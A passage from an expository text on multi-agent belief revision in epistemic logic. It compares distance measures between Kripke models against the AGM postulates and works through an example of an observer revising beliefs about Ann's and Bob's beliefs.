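| the best match between the models, unfolded into trees | yes | yes |
| the sets of worlds reached at each depth | yes | yes |

The last three meet all the conditions, provided deeper differences lose weight quickly enough and worlds are compared by how many facts they differ on. Caridroit and colleagues also turn Aucher's earlier similarity measure into a distance and find that it meets neither condition.

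All five distances yield revision operators that satisfy counterparts of the AGM postulates, but this guarantees little. Suppose the observer accepts the first small model and learns that the animal is not red. Every model in which it is not red is equally far away by depth of agreement, so the observer loses all beliefs about what Ann and Bob believe, as under the forgetful rule. In an example with three agents, Caridroit and colleagues find that only the last two distances in the table select a single model, one that keeps every belief the evidence does not affect. The distance that adds up the largest differences meets all the conditions but still leaves many models tied, because one agent's belief has to change as much as it can, and this hides smaller changes elsewhere.

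The method is also hard to apply in practice because a sentence may be true in infinitely many models. Caridroit and colleagues prove that, for their distances, the observer needs to consider only finitely many. Liang and Liu, in *A Model-Theoretic Approach to Belief Revision in Multi-Agent Belief Logic*, replace models with sentences that describe a model completely up to a given depth, of which there are finitely many. Their operator satisfies all the AGM postulates too. In their example, two people, a and b, believe that a has an apple, and each believes that the other believes it. Then a eats the apple and b gets another one. Liang and Liu suggest that b should still believe that a has an apple, and that a should still believe that b thinks so. This is reasonable, but the example describes a change in the world, which calls for a world-change update.

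In all these approaches the postulates apply to the observer's beliefs, and Ann's own beliefs may still violate them. We can check this with the distance based on sets of worlds. Ann and Bob again start with w1 and w2 accessible, and the observer learns that Ann now believes the animal is red. Suppose everything else in the model stays the same, so that only Ann's new accessible worlds affect the distance. The distance is then the largest number of facts on which a world in either her old or new set differs from its nearest counterpart in the other.

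| Ann's new accessible worlds | Distance from w1 and w2 |
|---|---|
| w1 | 1 |
| w1, w3 | 1 |
| w3 | 2 |

The first two are tied, so the observer keeps both models and no longer believes that Ann believes the animal is a bird. But the evidence was compatible with Ann's beliefs, so by Vacuity she should keep only w1. Vacuity does not apply to the observer's own revision, because the observer believed that Ann had no view on the colour, and the news contradicts that. To exclude the second model, we have to apply Vacuity to Ann herself, as Thielscher and Son do, and use the distance only for what her evidence does not settle.
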